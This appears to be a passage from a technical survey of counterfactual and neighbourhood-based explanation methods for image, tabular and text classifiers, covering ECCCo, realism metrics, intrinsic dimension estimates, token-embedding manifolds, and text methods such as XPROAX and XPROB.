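The right baseline removes reconstruction errors, but the decoder also influences what changes during the search. A classifier might detect smiles only from a few bright pixels at the corners of the mouth. A decoder trained on faces can't easily brighten those pixels alone, because in real faces they appear with raised cheeks and narrowed eyes. The counterfactual would show a complete smile, and a viewer would wrongly conclude that the classifier recognises smiles as people do.

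The thermometer example has the same problem. The classifier f = x₁ uses only the first thermometer, yet the counterfactual (4, 4) changes both readings, just as conditional Shapley values assign credit to both.

A more powerful decoder can make this harder to notice. Dombrowski and colleagues shrank their StyleGAN faces to 64 × 64 pixels before giving them to the classifier, so each pixel it received summarised 256 pixels of the picture a person would see. Individual strands of hair and fine skin texture therefore came from StyleGAN, and the classifier had no access to them.

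*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the ambiguity by using three methods to turn a handwritten nine, which a simple network classifies correctly, into a seven. One result was almost identical to the original, one looked like an adversarial example, and REVISE produced a much more convincing seven. The network was highly confident in all three, so the prediction alone can't show which image best represents what the network has learned about sevens.

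### ECCCo: realism from the classifier itself

Altmeyer and colleagues distinguish two aims for a counterfactual. It is plausible if it could have come from the real data of the target class, and faithful if it could have come from the distribution that the classifier has learned for that class.

They define this second distribution by treating the classifier as a generative model. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class before the softmax. They define the energy of an input for a class as minus that class's logit, so inputs with high logits have low energy and count as likely. They draw samples by starting with random noise and repeatedly moving it towards lower energy, adding a little new noise each time.

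Their method, ECCCo, needs no VAE and no samples during the search. It looks directly in the input space for the x′ that minimises

classification loss + λ₁ · distance + λ₂ · energy + λ₃ · uncertainty.

ECCCo's uncertainty term comes from conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples much as Deep k-Nearest Neighbors does to calibrate its credibility scores. Conformal prediction returns the set of labels that are reasonable for an input, and ECCCo penalises inputs for which this set is large. A variant, ECCCo+, restricts the search to the main directions of variation in the data, found with PCA.

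Altmeyer and colleagues measure a counterfactual's unfaithfulness as its average distance from samples of the classifier's distribution, and its implausibility as its average distance from real examples of the target class. Lower values are better for both. They compared the methods on eight datasets. These are the results for California house prices with two types of classifier, an ensemble of ordinary networks and an ensemble of joint energy models, which are also trained to generate data.

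| Method | Unfaithfulness, ordinary | Implausibility, ordinary | Unfaithfulness, joint energy | Implausibility, joint energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search in the input space | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| ECCCo+ | 3.88 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 0.60 |

For the ordinary networks, REVISE produced realistic houses and ECCCo produced very unrealistic ones. Altmeyer and colleagues see ECCCo's result as a strength, because users can tell from an unrealistic counterfactual that the classifier has learned little about what real houses look like. For the joint energy models, all three newer methods produced more realistic counterfactuals than the plain search.

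The evidence against VAEs is weaker than the argument against them. REVISE was more faithful than the plain search for both classifiers, and as faithful as ECCCo for the joint energy models. On handwritten digits, ECCCo and REVISE barely differed, with unfaithfulness of 0.243 and 0.248 for the simple network and 0.248 for both with a convolutional network. The measure also favours ECCCo, because ECCCo minimises the same energy used to generate the reference samples.

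A more basic problem with using an ordinary classifier's logits is that adding the same amount to all of them changes the energy but not the softmax. The logits (2, 0) and (12, 10) both give the first class a probability of 88%, but their energies differ by 10. If the added amount varies from input to input, two classifiers can make identical predictions everywhere and still have different learned distributions. Ordinary training doesn't determine this amount, so part of what counts as faithful under ECCCo's definition may be as arbitrary as the off-manifold gradient. Joint energy training does constrain it, which makes the definition more convincing for models trained that way.

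ECCCo also needs gradients, and its settings need careful tuning because the search sometimes overshoots while lowering the energy. Like REVISE's, its counterfactuals tend to be further from the original than those of a plain search, so an applicant would have to change more.

In his doctoral thesis, *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI* (2026), Altmeyer calls it misguided to make explanations plausible at all costs, because this can lead people to trust untrustworthy models. He proposes using faithful counterfactuals during training so that the classifier's counterfactuals become more plausible. Like adversarial training, this doesn't help to explain an existing classifier. For a deployed classifier, a sensible check is to compare the decoder's counterfactual with one found directly in the input space. If a change too faint to see produces the same new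 prediction, the decoder's counterfactual shows only one way to change the prediction, and perhaps not the easiest.

### Measuring realism

Two common scores use autoencoders to judge whether a counterfactual x′ is realistic. Van Looveren and Klaise proposed both. For IM1, one trains an autoencoder A_t on images of the target class only and another, A_o, on images of the original class only. The score compares their reconstruction errors:

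IM1 = ‖x′ − A_t(x′)‖ / (‖x′ − A_o(x′)‖ + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the errors are 2 for the target class and 4 for the original class, IM1 is about 0.5. A value below 1 means that the picture fits the target class better.

IM2 uses a third autoencoder, A, trained on all classes:

IM2 = ‖A_t(x′) − A(x′)‖ / (‖x′‖₁ + ε).

A low value means that the autoencoder for the target class and the general one agree about the picture. But the denominator, ‖x′‖₁, is the sum of the pixel values, so a picture with more bright pixels can get a better score without being more realistic. Dombrowski and colleagues rejected IM2 for this reason and reported only IM1:

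| Images | Digits, four to nine | Faces, not blond to blond |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.250 | 1.160 |
| Gradient in the input space | 1.603 | 1.144 |
| Gradient in the flow's latent space | 1.056 | 0.807 |

The latent search did best on both datasets, but its score for digits is still slightly above 1. By this measure, the pictures fit fours about as well as nines, even though the classifier was 99% confident that they were nines. The adversarial examples also scored much better than the original digits, which suggests that IM1 doesn't cleanly separate meaningful changes from noise. DFKI adds that small perturbations can affect autoencoders and that reconstruction quality varies between classes. Training an autoencoder for every class also takes a lot of compute.

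Dombrowski and colleagues didn't use the Fréchet inception distance because their counterfactuals come from the generative model, so the score would mostly measure that model's quality. None of these scores measures whether the changes involve the features the classifier relies on. Any realistic image of a nine could get a good IM1 score, even if the search that produced it never used the classifier.

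*Clarity* (2022) reports that REVISE's pictures, judged by eye, were generally better and less noisy than those from searches in pixel space, though some were still unrealistic. It also describes a version that searches for a picture several classifiers agree on. This may improve realism, but the result explains the group of classifiers instead of any one of them.

Few researchers have tested such pictures on people. Dombrowski and colleagues mention several user studies with between 9 and 60 participants, each covering a limited set of counterfactuals. Guidotti and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour classifier in place of human participants. They gave it a few labelled examples and measured how well it classified new images. With up to four examples, it did better when the examples were images generated by ABELE than when they were real images selected by two standard methods. With more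 examples, one of the standard methods did better. For future work, Guidotti and colleagues suggest a more direct test in which people use the explanations to make decisions in a specific task. Unlike asking people how natural a picture looks, such a test could show whether the picture helps them understand the classifier.

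## Why images meet these requirements more often than text

Most of the methods described so far explain classifiers of images or tables. Melamed and Caruana object that text isn't continuous, but this objection covers several separate requirements. A method may need examples close to the input, small changes that lead to other valid inputs, a distance that reflects meaning, or enough data to learn which values occur together. Images don't meet all of these requirements either, and small tables of discrete features meet some that images don't.

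### How many examples it takes to cover the data

Suppose the data fill a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and we want every input to have an example within about 0.1 of it along each side. Dividing each side into ten equal parts creates 10ᵈ cells, and each cell needs an example. That means 1,000 examples in three dimensions, ten billion in ten dimensions and 10²⁶ in 26.

*The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (Koulakis and Seibold, 2026) notes that n examples on an even grid in d dimensions are about n^(−1/d) apart. The 698 pictures of the face sculpture vary in three ways, so their spacing is about 0.11 and they have close neighbours. If they varied in 26 ways, the spacing would be 0.78, and even the nearest picture would usually look very different from the input.

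The d in this calculation is the intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which the data vary locally. The number of pixels matters much less. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, using images of two dog breeds generated by a GAN, which let them control how many latent numbers varied. When they raised this number from 16 to 128, a classifier needed more examples to reach the same accuracy. Enlarging the images from 16 × 16 to 256 × 256 pixels made little difference to the number of examples needed.

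### Measuring the intrinsic dimension of images

Pope and colleagues estimated intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbours, using a method by Levina and Bickel. In m dimensions, the number of data points within a radius r grows like rᵐ. If m is large, a slightly larger radius takes in many more points, so an input's nearest neighbours are all at nearly the same distance. Let Tⱼ be the distance to the j-th nearest neighbour. The estimate from k neighbours is

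m̂ = (k − 1) / Σ log(Tₖ / Tⱼ),

where the sum runs from j = 1 to k − 1. With two neighbours, the estimate is 2.5 if the second is 50% further away than the first, and 10.5 if it is only 10% further away.

For ImageNet, this method gave dimension estimates between 26 and 43, depending on k. These are tiny compared with the 150,528 numbers in each photograph, but they are probably too low. When Pope and colleagues added enough random noise to CIFAR10 to make its true dimension at least 2,560, their estimates were only 136 to 197. For 10,000 GAN images, their estimates were between 20 and 32, and stayed almost the same whether they varied 64 or 128 of the GAN's latent numbers.

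The formula assumes that an input's neighbours are close enough for the manifold around it to look flat and evenly filled. In high dimensions, the neighbours may be spread over much of the dataset, which lowers the estimate. *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues, 2026) corrects for small samples by fitting its own formula to artificial data of known dimension. The correction depends on the range of dimensions in the artificial data, which was 1 to 20 for standard test shapes but 10 to 40 for most real datasets, so a rough guess at the dimension influences the estimate.

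Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, also use the angles between the directions from an input to its neighbours, which vary less as the dimension rises. They compare the distances and angles with those in simulated data of each possible dimension. Four versions of their method estimated between 22 and 59 dimensions for photographs of butterflies. For koalas, one version's estimate rose from 24.9 to 72.2 when they standardised the contrast of each photograph, even though this removes variation from the data.

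Diffusion models provide another way to estimate the manifold's dimension. When a diffusion model removes a little noise from an image, its corrections point back towards the manifold, so the number of independent directions they never take should equal the manifold's dimension. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites estimates of 66 dimensions for handwritten 1s and 152 for 9s, and describes the earlier neighbour-based estimates as severely low.

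| Images | Pope and colleagues, whole dataset | Huang and colleagues, two classes | Diffusion models, single digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 7–13 | 14–20 | 66–152 |
| CIFAR10 | 13–26 | 16–34 | – |
| ImageNet | 26–43 | 21–59 | – |

At a spacing of 0.1, even the lowest estimate for the digits, 7 dimensions, would require ten million examples, and 13 dimensions would require ten trillion. The MNIST training set has 60,000. For ImageNet, 26 dimensions would require 10²⁶ photographs, but the usual training set has about 1.3 million. Neighbours in pixel space are therefore sparse for images too, which is why Anders and colleagues used decoders instead of neighbours for colour photographs.

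The calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that the data vary equally in every direction. A direction in which they vary only a tenth as much needs one cell instead of ten. If 35 of 40 directions were like this, 100,000 examples would be enough.

A decoder still needs data to learn the manifold. Koulakis and Seibold trained a VAE on images of simple shapes that varied in size, rotation and position, then measured the largest distance from the true manifold to the learned one. This error shrank roughly in proportion to n^(−1/d) or more slowly, where n is the number of training images and d is the manifold's dimension, so the VAE had no advantage over fitting flat planes to neighbours. Their tests cover at most four dimensions, far fewer than photographs have. In *Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026), diffusion models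 trained on 1,000 to 10,000 images produced much more realistic results when the intrinsic dimension was 10 than when it was 100. The gap widened slightly as the number of images grew.

A learned representation is usually what makes neighbours useful for photographs. Huang and colleagues found that the estimated dimension rose and then fell towards the output in four image networks. The last layers of a classifier can discard variation that doesn't affect the class, such as a dog's position in the picture, so photographs that are far apart in pixel space can be close in those layers. Text classifiers have such layers too, which is why Deep k-Nearest Neighbors could be extended from images to text. Coverage therefore doesn't clearly favour images for methods that look up examples.

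### Small steps between words

Images have a clearer advantage when a method changes the input gradually. Real token embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but suppose they have only two, with "good" at (1, 0), "fine" at (0.6, 0.3) and "dull" at (−0.8, 0.1). The gradient tells us to move "good" to the left. Since the result has to be a word, we replace the point we reach with the nearest word:

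| Step to the left | Point reached | Distance to "good" | Distance to "fine" | Distance to "dull" | Nearest word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (0.8, 0) | 0.20 | 0.36 | 1.60 | good |
| 1.0 | (0, 0) | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.81 | fine |
| 1.2 | (−0.2, 0) | 1.20 | 0.85 | 0.61 | dull |

The first step does not change the text. The second changes the word but keeps the review positive, and a slightly longer step makes it negative. Any step shorter than 0.31 leaves "good" in place. The nearest other word, "fine", is 0.5 away and "dull" is 1.8 away, so a neural network's slope at "good" may poorly predict its score at either word.

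Digital images are technically also discrete, since a pixel usually has 256 brightness levels. But rounding a pixel to the nearest level changes it by at most 0.2% of the full range, which nobody would notice. Text differs because its smallest possible step is much larger, usually a whole word or word piece.

Changing one word can also require changing another. Replacing "dull" with "exciting" in "a dull film" gives "a exciting film", so "a" must become "an". Neighbouring pixels also depend on each other, but a decoder can change them together by small amounts.

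Tabular data falls between images and text. An applicant's income can rise by a pound, but a categorical feature has to jump from one value to another. If there are only a few categories, a search can try them all.

### Do word vectors lie on a manifold?

The three words in the example lie on a flat plane, so small steps can fail even when the word vectors lie on a perfect manifold. In *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested whether the token embeddings of four open language models (GPT2, Llemma7B, Mistral7B and Pythia6.9B) lie on a manifold.

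The test relies on the same growth rule as the estimates for images. On a smooth d-dimensional manifold, the number of tokens within a small radius r of a given token grows like rᵈ. Plotting the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of the radius should then give a straight line with slope d. For each token, the test works as follows:

1. Count the tokens within each radius.
2. Estimate the slope of the plot over different ranges of radii.
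3. If the slope changes significantly, reject the hypothesis that the nearby tokens form a manifold.
4. If the slope increases with the radius, also reject the weaker hypothesis that they form a fiber bundle.

A long, thin strip of paper illustrates the weaker hypothesis. Up close it has two dimensions, but from further away it looks like a line, so the slope falls from 2 to 1. A fiber bundle allows the slope to fall but not to rise. Such a fall can occur when noise surrounds a simpler shape. Robinson and colleagues tested for a rise separately at small and large radii, using a significance level of 0.001 throughout.

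| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejected | Fiber bundle rejected, small radii | Fiber bundle rejected, large radii | Median dimension, small radii | Median dimension, large radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 | 7 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 | 1 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 | 2 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 0 | 108 | 5 |

The test rejects the manifold hypothesis at only about one token in a thousand. Robinson and colleagues write that their p-values account for multiple testing. Without a correction, a significance level of 0.001 would produce about 50 false rejections among 50,000 tokens, which is close to the numbers they report. The smallest p-values are convincing with or without a correction. For GPT2, the smallest is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, whereas the smallest of 50,000 chance results would typically be around 2 × 10⁻⁵. So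 there is good evidence that some tokens are irregular, but it is less certain how many are.

A second argument uses the dimension estimates for all the tokens. A connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere, but the small-radius estimates for GPT2 vary widely, with a quarter at 20 or lower and another quarter at 531 or higher. Some of this variation may be estimation error, since few tokens lie within a small radius. For Llemma7B, the median estimate equals the number of entries in each vector, so the estimates show no low-dimensional structure at short range.

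Robinson and colleagues suggest that words with several meanings or grammatical roles may cause irregularities. Their examples include "monitor" in Mistral7B and "affect" in GPT2, both of which can be a noun or a verb. But many English words have more than one role, so a few examples are weak evidence for this explanation.

Failing to reject the hypothesis also doesn't establish that the tokens form a manifold. In addition, the test has to assume a limit on how sharply the manifold can bend. Robinson and colleagues express this limit as the reach, the largest distance from the manifold within which every point has a single closest point on it. They estimated the reach by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens. If the true reach is smaller than their estimate, the test may reject the hypothesis only because the manifold is strongly curved.

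They also prove that, under certain conditions, irregularities in the token embeddings carry over to a model's output. All four models meet these conditions with the large-radius dimensions, but only Mistral7B and Pythia6.9B do with the small-radius dimensions. They expect prompts with irregular tokens to produce less stable responses, but leave testing this to future work.

### Vectors for whole texts

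These results apply to the vectors of individual tokens. Robinson and colleagues distinguish these from the single vector that a deeper layer computes for a whole sequence. Conformity leave-one-out compares whole-sequence vectors, which could have a useful structure even if the token vectors don't.

*Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Nguyen and Luu, 2022) provides some evidence of such structure. Nguyen and Luu assume that the text vectors computed by models such as BERT lie on several separate manifolds. An ordinary GAN can't reproduce the gaps between these manifolds, because its generator is a continuous function and so maps a connected latent space to a connected set of outputs. They therefore give the generator an extra latent variable with a fixed list of values, each of which can select a different manifold.

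To classify a new text, the method computes its vector and uses a second network to choose the manifold. It then generates random vectors on that manifold and gives the classifier the one closest to the original vector. This projection is meant to resist attacks that replace words with similar ones until the prediction changes. Under one such attack on film reviews, it raised BERT's accuracy from 2.3% to 44.2%. On unaltered reviews, accuracy was about 92% with or without it.

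Nguyen and Luu attribute the improvement to moving the attacked vectors back to the manifold. The random draws may also help by making the classifier's responses harder for an attacker to predict. Either way, the method produces a vector and has no decoder to turn it into a sentence, so it can't produce a readable counterfactual.

### When one word reverses the meaning

Compare three short reviews:

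- "I would recommend this film."
- "I would not recommend this film."
- "Everyone should go and see it."

The first two reviews differ by one word but have opposite meanings. The third has no words in common with the first but expresses the same opinion. If we measure distance by the number of words that differ, the nearest neighbour of the first review is the second, which has the opposite label.

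A classifier that handles negation should give the first and third reviews similar representations. If it ignores "not", the first two will have similar representations instead. Showing those two as neighbours would reveal this flaw, which a distance computed with a different, better language model could hide. This is a reason to compute distances from the representations of the classifier being explained.

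Changing a few pixels in an ordinary photograph rarely changes what a person sees, whereas adding "not" often reverses a sentence's meaning. Pixel distance can also mislead. A slight rotation changes many pixels but not what the image shows, while a small spot on a medical scan can change the diagnosis. For tables, the distance depends on how one scales the columns.

The second review would be a poor neighbour for supporting a positive prediction, but it is an ideal counterfactual because it shows exactly which word matters. But such close pairs are rare in real data, as they are in Keane and Smyth's tables.

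### How many combinations the data have to cover

Realistic replacements depend on the values of the other features, so a method has to learn which combinations occur. Ten binary features have only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so a modest dataset can contain many of them several times. Discreteness helped with Frye and colleagues' drug data because it made exact matches possible.

There are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible sequences of 20 words from a vocabulary of 50,000. Most are nonsense, but even with only ten plausible words at each position, there would be 10²⁰ sequences. A collection of a trillion words contains at most a trillion sequences of 20 words, so it could cover no more than one in 100 million of these.

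Slightly changing the brightness of a digit image rarely changes what it shows, so a generative model can apply what it learns from one image to many similar ones. This helps because an image with 784 pixels and 256 brightness levels has about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible combinations of pixel values, and no dataset covers more than a tiny fraction of them. Neither discreteness alone nor the number of combinations therefore explains why text is harder.

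For text, a model has to learn which word substitutions preserve the meaning. "Film" can usually replace "movie", but "dull" can't replace "good" without changing the opinion. Language models learn many such relationships from large collections of text, so they can suggest words for a gap even when the exact context never appeared in their training text.

| Requirement | Images | Tables | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
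| Examples close to the input | Sparse in pixel space for most datasets, but learned representations help | Often available with few columns, sparse with many | Sparse when compared word by word, but learned representations help |
| Small steps to other valid inputs | Yes, if the pixels change together | Yes for numerical columns, no for categories | No, because the smallest change is usually a whole word or word piece |
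| A distance that reflects meaning | Pixel distance works for simple, centred images, and others need a learned distance | Depends on how one scales the columns | Word overlap fails on negation and paraphrase, so text needs a learned distance |
| Tangent directions | A useful approximation, but hard to estimate for photographs | Only for numerical columns | Of little use for single words, possibly useful for whole-text vectors |
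| Realistic values for missing parts | Needs a generative model | Counting works for a few discrete columns, and larger tables need a model | Needs a language model |

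## Methods adapted to text

A small step away from one word's embedding rarely reaches another word, so methods for text need a different way to stay near the data. An autoencoder can give whole sentences a continuous latent space, and a language model can generate words to fill a gap. Another approach generates no text and discards gradients that probably point off the manifold. It is also possible to change a language model's internal vectors instead of the words.

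### XSPELLS: sampling sentences at random

LIME makes altered copies of a text by deleting words at random. This leaves broken sentences, and a short text has very few shortened versions. "Great food" has only three: "great", "food" and an empty text. A decoder can produce as many neighbouring sentences as the explanation needs, including some with words that are not in the input.

XSPELLS, by Lampridis, Guidotti and Ruggieri, adapts ABELE to text. It also fits a decision tree in a latent space, but it uses a VAE and samples the latent vectors at random. It shows the user sentences with the same prediction, sentences with the opposite prediction, and the most common words in each group.

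In *XPROAX*, Cai, Zimek and Ntoutsi (2021) tried XSPELLS on the restaurant review "fries are n't worth coming back". The sentences it returned included "dave is excellent" and "who makes me money last". Neither has anything to do with fries, so a user can't tell which words of the review led to the prediction. Cai and colleagues attribute this to random sampling, which covers a high-dimensional latent space poorly, but the VAE can also be a cause.

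### When the decoder ignores the latent vector

A sentence decoder usually writes one word at a time, using the words it has already written. After "I would not", it can predict "recommend" without using the latent vector z. The penalty KL(q(z|x) ‖ N(0, I)) increases the training loss when z carries information about the sentence. If that information would lower a sentence's reconstruction error by 2 but add 3 to the penalty, the total loss is lower without it. Training then pushes the encoder towards outputting the same standard Gaussian for every sentence, and the decoder becomes an ordinary language model.

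Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2016) encountered this failure in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*. They reduced it by phasing in the penalty and by hiding some of the previous words from the decoder during training, so that it had to rely on z. Image decoders that produce all the pixels at once are less prone to the problem because they have no earlier pixels to predict from.

If the decoder ignores z, vectors close to the input's encoding decode to sentences that are no more similar to the input than any others, so these sentences are of little use for an explanation.

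### XPROAX: moving from opposite examples towards the input

Cai, Zimek and Ntoutsi replaced the VAE with a denoising adversarial autoencoder. Like ABELE's autoencoder, it uses a discriminator instead of the KL penalty. It is also trained to restore damaged sentences. "The pizza was good" and "the pizza was bad" both become "the pizza was" if they lose their last word. The encoder maps this fragment to a single point in the latent space, and the decoder may have to restore either sentence from it, so training pulls the two sentences together. This helps with counterfactuals, because sentences that share most of their words can be neighbours even if their meanings are opposite.

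Their method, XPROAX, starts from real texts instead of random vectors:

1. Encode a corpus of 20,000 real texts and run the classifier on them. Among those with the opposite prediction from the input's, select the 25 with the closest latent vectors. Cai and colleagues call these landmarks.
2. Draw two landmarks at random and place evenly spaced points on the line between their latent vectors.
3. Decode these points and run the classifier on the results. From each point that still has the opposite prediction, place further points on the line to the input.
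4. Decode the new points and store them as neighbours. The closest one with the opposite prediction becomes a new landmark.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are 25 new landmarks, then start another round with these. Stop when the rounds no longer find closer ones.
6. Keep equal numbers of the closest sentences with each prediction, and fit a linear model to the words they contain, giving closer sentences more weight.

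Suppose the latent space has one dimension, the input is at 0 and a landmark is at 4. Three evenly spaced points between them lie at 1, 2 and 3. If the prediction changes between 1 and 2, the sentence at 2 becomes the new landmark, and the next round tries 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The search therefore closes in on the place where the prediction changes. (The printed formula has a sign error. Taken literally, it would start at 4 and move away from the input, to 5, 6 and 7.)

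The linear model also assigns importance to words that occur only in the generated sentences, and these can reveal errors that deleting words can't. A random forest classified the review of the fries as positive. LIME and XPROAX both attributed this to "worth", but XPROAX also gave a strong negative weight to "not", which isn't in the review. Replacing "n't" with "not" reversed the prediction, so the classifier evidently detected the negation when it was spelled "not" but missed it when it was spelled "n't".

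*Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples* (Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues, 2023) gives another example, using XPROA, a revised version of the method. A neural network correctly classified "the desserts were very bland" as negative, and the explanation gave "sausage" a high negative weight. One of the generated sentences was "the sausage were very good", which the network also classified as negative. "Sausage" appeared fewer than 20 times in the 20,000 training texts, and more than four times as often in negative texts as in positive ones. The network had apparently learned from these few texts to associate the word with the negative class.

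### Results for XPROAX

The tests used Yelp restaurant reviews of at most 16 words and the titles of Amazon product reviews. Texts in both datasets averaged under nine words. Cai and colleagues trained the autoencoder on 200,000 texts, ten times as many as they used to train the classifiers.

They first used R², which is 1 for a perfect match, to measure how well the linear model reproduces the classifier's scores on the generated sentences. XPROA scored between 0.86 and 0.93 and LIME between 0.76 and 0.88, with XPROA ahead in all four combinations of dataset and classifier. But each method is scored on its own neighbouring sentences, so XPROA may have scored higher partly because its sentences are easier to fit. XSPELLS reproduced 100% of the predicted classes, which is even less informative, because a sufficiently deep decision tree can memorise any set of sentences.

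The main test edits the input according to the explanation. It masks words that support the prediction, adds or repeats words that count against it, and measures how far the classifier's confidence falls. The table includes XPROB, a related method without an autoencoder.

| Data and classifier | LIME | XSPELLS | XPROA | XPROB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, random forest | 0.204 | 0.109 | 0.503 | 0.509 |
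| Amazon, neural network | 0.343 | 0.106 | 0.567 | 0.610 |
| Yelp, random forest | 0.370 | 0.250 | 0.751 | 0.690 |
| Yelp, neural network | 0.506 | 0.288 | 0.827 | 0.819 |

The comparison puts LIME at a disadvantage because LIME can't suggest new words, and adding "terrible" to a favourable review will usually lower the score. In 2021, Cai and colleagues checked for this with a baseline that deleted up to three random words and inserted a strong word of the opposite sentiment. The classifier's confidence fell by 0.14 to 0.29 for the baseline and by 0.51 to 0.83 for XPROAX, so insertion alone doesn't explain the result. XSPELLS did worse than the baseline in all four cases. But the edited texts can be as unnatural as LIME's, so a large fall in confidence is only indirect evidence that the explanation describes how the classifier behaves on real reviews.

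The two papers reported different results on stability. In 2021, XPROAX seemed more stable than LIME on a few hand-picked short phrases. In 2023, Cai and colleagues combined 20 adjectives with 10 nouns and put each pair into five similar phrases, such as "great pizza" and "the pizza is great". They measured how similar the explanations were across the five phrases. LIME scored 0.819 and XPROA 0.776, out of a maximum of 1. Cai and colleagues attribute XPROA's lower score to the variety of its generated sentences, which bring different new words into each linear model.

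They also tested how much depends on the autoencoder by putting a VAE with the same network structure into XPROA:

| Autoencoder | Numbers in the latent vector | Reconstruction error | Fall in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising | 32 | 11.77 | 0.464 |
| Denoising | 128 | 3.93 | 0.567 |
| VAE | 32 | 25.23 | 0.329 |
| VAE | 128 | 27.75 | 0.332 |

With the VAE, XPROA was no better than LIME, which scored 0.343 on the same data and classifier. For "stay the hell away from this book", the VAE produced neighbours such as "where s roy with the rest?". A longer latent vector helped the denoising autoencoder but not the VAE, perhaps because the VAE's decoder made little use of the vector. Cai and colleagues didn't measure this directly, though, and the KL penalty can harm reconstruction even when the decoder does use the vector.

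Neither paper tests texts longer than a sentence or two. Fitting several paragraphs into 128 numbers is much harder, and Cai and colleagues left longer documents to future work.

### XPROB: editing real sentences

Autoencoders are neural networks and hard to interpret, so a user can't tell whether the classifier or the autoencoder caused a strange explanation. In *Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation by Probability-Based Editing*, Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2024) object that such methods explain one black box with another, possibly more complicated one. Their method, XPROB, uses word counts instead of an autoencoder.

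It starts from real texts with the opposite prediction that share words with the input, and works the input's words into them one at a time. For each word w, it considers inserting w at every position or replacing a stretch of m words with it. It chooses the edit with the highest value of

P(w | previous word) · P(w | next word) / eᵐ,

where both probabilities are simple frequencies in a corpus. The divisor discourages edits that replace many words.

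Suppose we want to put "bland" into "the desserts were very good". In the corpus, "bland" follows 2% of the occurrences of "very", and 0.1% of texts end with it (the numbers are invented). Replacing "good" scores 0.02 × 0.001 / e, about 7 in a million. Inserting "bland" before "good" would produce "bland good", which never occurs in the corpus, so XPROB uses a minimum probability, which is 1/20,001 for 20,000 texts. The insertion scores about 1 in a million, so XPROB replaces "good" instead.

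XPROB considers only the adjacent words, so it produces sentences such as "love this a story". It still lowered confidence about as much as XPROA did and was more stable, with a similarity of 0.888. It was also faster, taking about one second per explanation compared with 4 to 17 seconds.

This result complicates the case for realistic sentences. The random forests in these tests used word frequencies and ignored word order, so "this story i love" and "i love this story" were the same input to them. Bad grammar couldn't mislead them, so a decoder that corrects it could help little. The neural networks processed words in order, but XPROB remained competitive on them too. The 2024 paper also explains BERT and again reports competitive results. In these tests, having relevant words in the neighbouring sentences seems to matter more than whether those sentences are grammatical.

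### Filling a gap with a masked language model

A masked language model, such as BERT, learns to predict hidden words from the words on both sides. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP Models through Input Marginalization*, used one much as FIDO uses an inpainter. They hide one word, let the model propose replacements, and average the classifier's output over them. The importance of the word is

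f(y | x) − Σ p(w | x₋ᵢ) · f(y | x with w in position i),

where the sum runs over the possible replacements w. Kim and colleagues compare log-odds instead of probabilities, but the principle is the same.

Suppose a classifier gives "The film was poor" a negative score of 0.90. With "poor" hidden, the language model makes three suggestions:

| Replacement | Probability | Negative score | Product |
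|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| poor | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| short | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 |

The average score is 0.49, so "poor" gets an importance of 0.90 − 0.49 = 0.41. The classifier receives only complete sentences, whereas conformity leave-one-out would give it the fragment "The film was".

One of the replacements is the original word, which pulls the average towards 0.90. Leaving it out and rescaling the other two probabilities gives an average of 0.31 and an importance of 0.59. The figure of 0.41 measures what the word adds to what the context already suggests, while 0.59 measures how the prediction changes when the word is always replaced with a different one.

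The result also depends on the language model. If a model trained on harsher reviews gave the three words probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the average would be 0.70 and the importance only 0.20, although the classifier is the same. Redundant text also lowers the importance. In "The film was poor and I regret paying to see it", the second half makes most replacements negative, so "poor" has low importance. The inpainter that restored the rose hips caused the same problem.

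Hiding several words at once would help with redundancy, but the replacements then have to fit each other. Suppose the hidden words in "We flew to ___ ___" are equally likely to be "New York" or "Los Angeles". If the model fills each gap independently, half of the results will be "New Angeles" or "Los York". Filling the gaps one after the other avoids this but takes longer. Even when only one word is hidden at a time, an exact average over BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000 word pieces would require about 600,000 runs of the classifier for a 20-word sentence. Kim and colleagues therefore skip very unlikely words.

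In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) instead propose changing the classifier, by training it on incomplete texts as well as complete ones, as with Steerling-8B. They argue that if a classifier was never trained on texts with missing words, its response to them depends partly on its random starting weights, and so does the explanation. Their method needs no second model to fill the gaps, but it comes too late for a classifier that is already in use.

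### Edits by large language models

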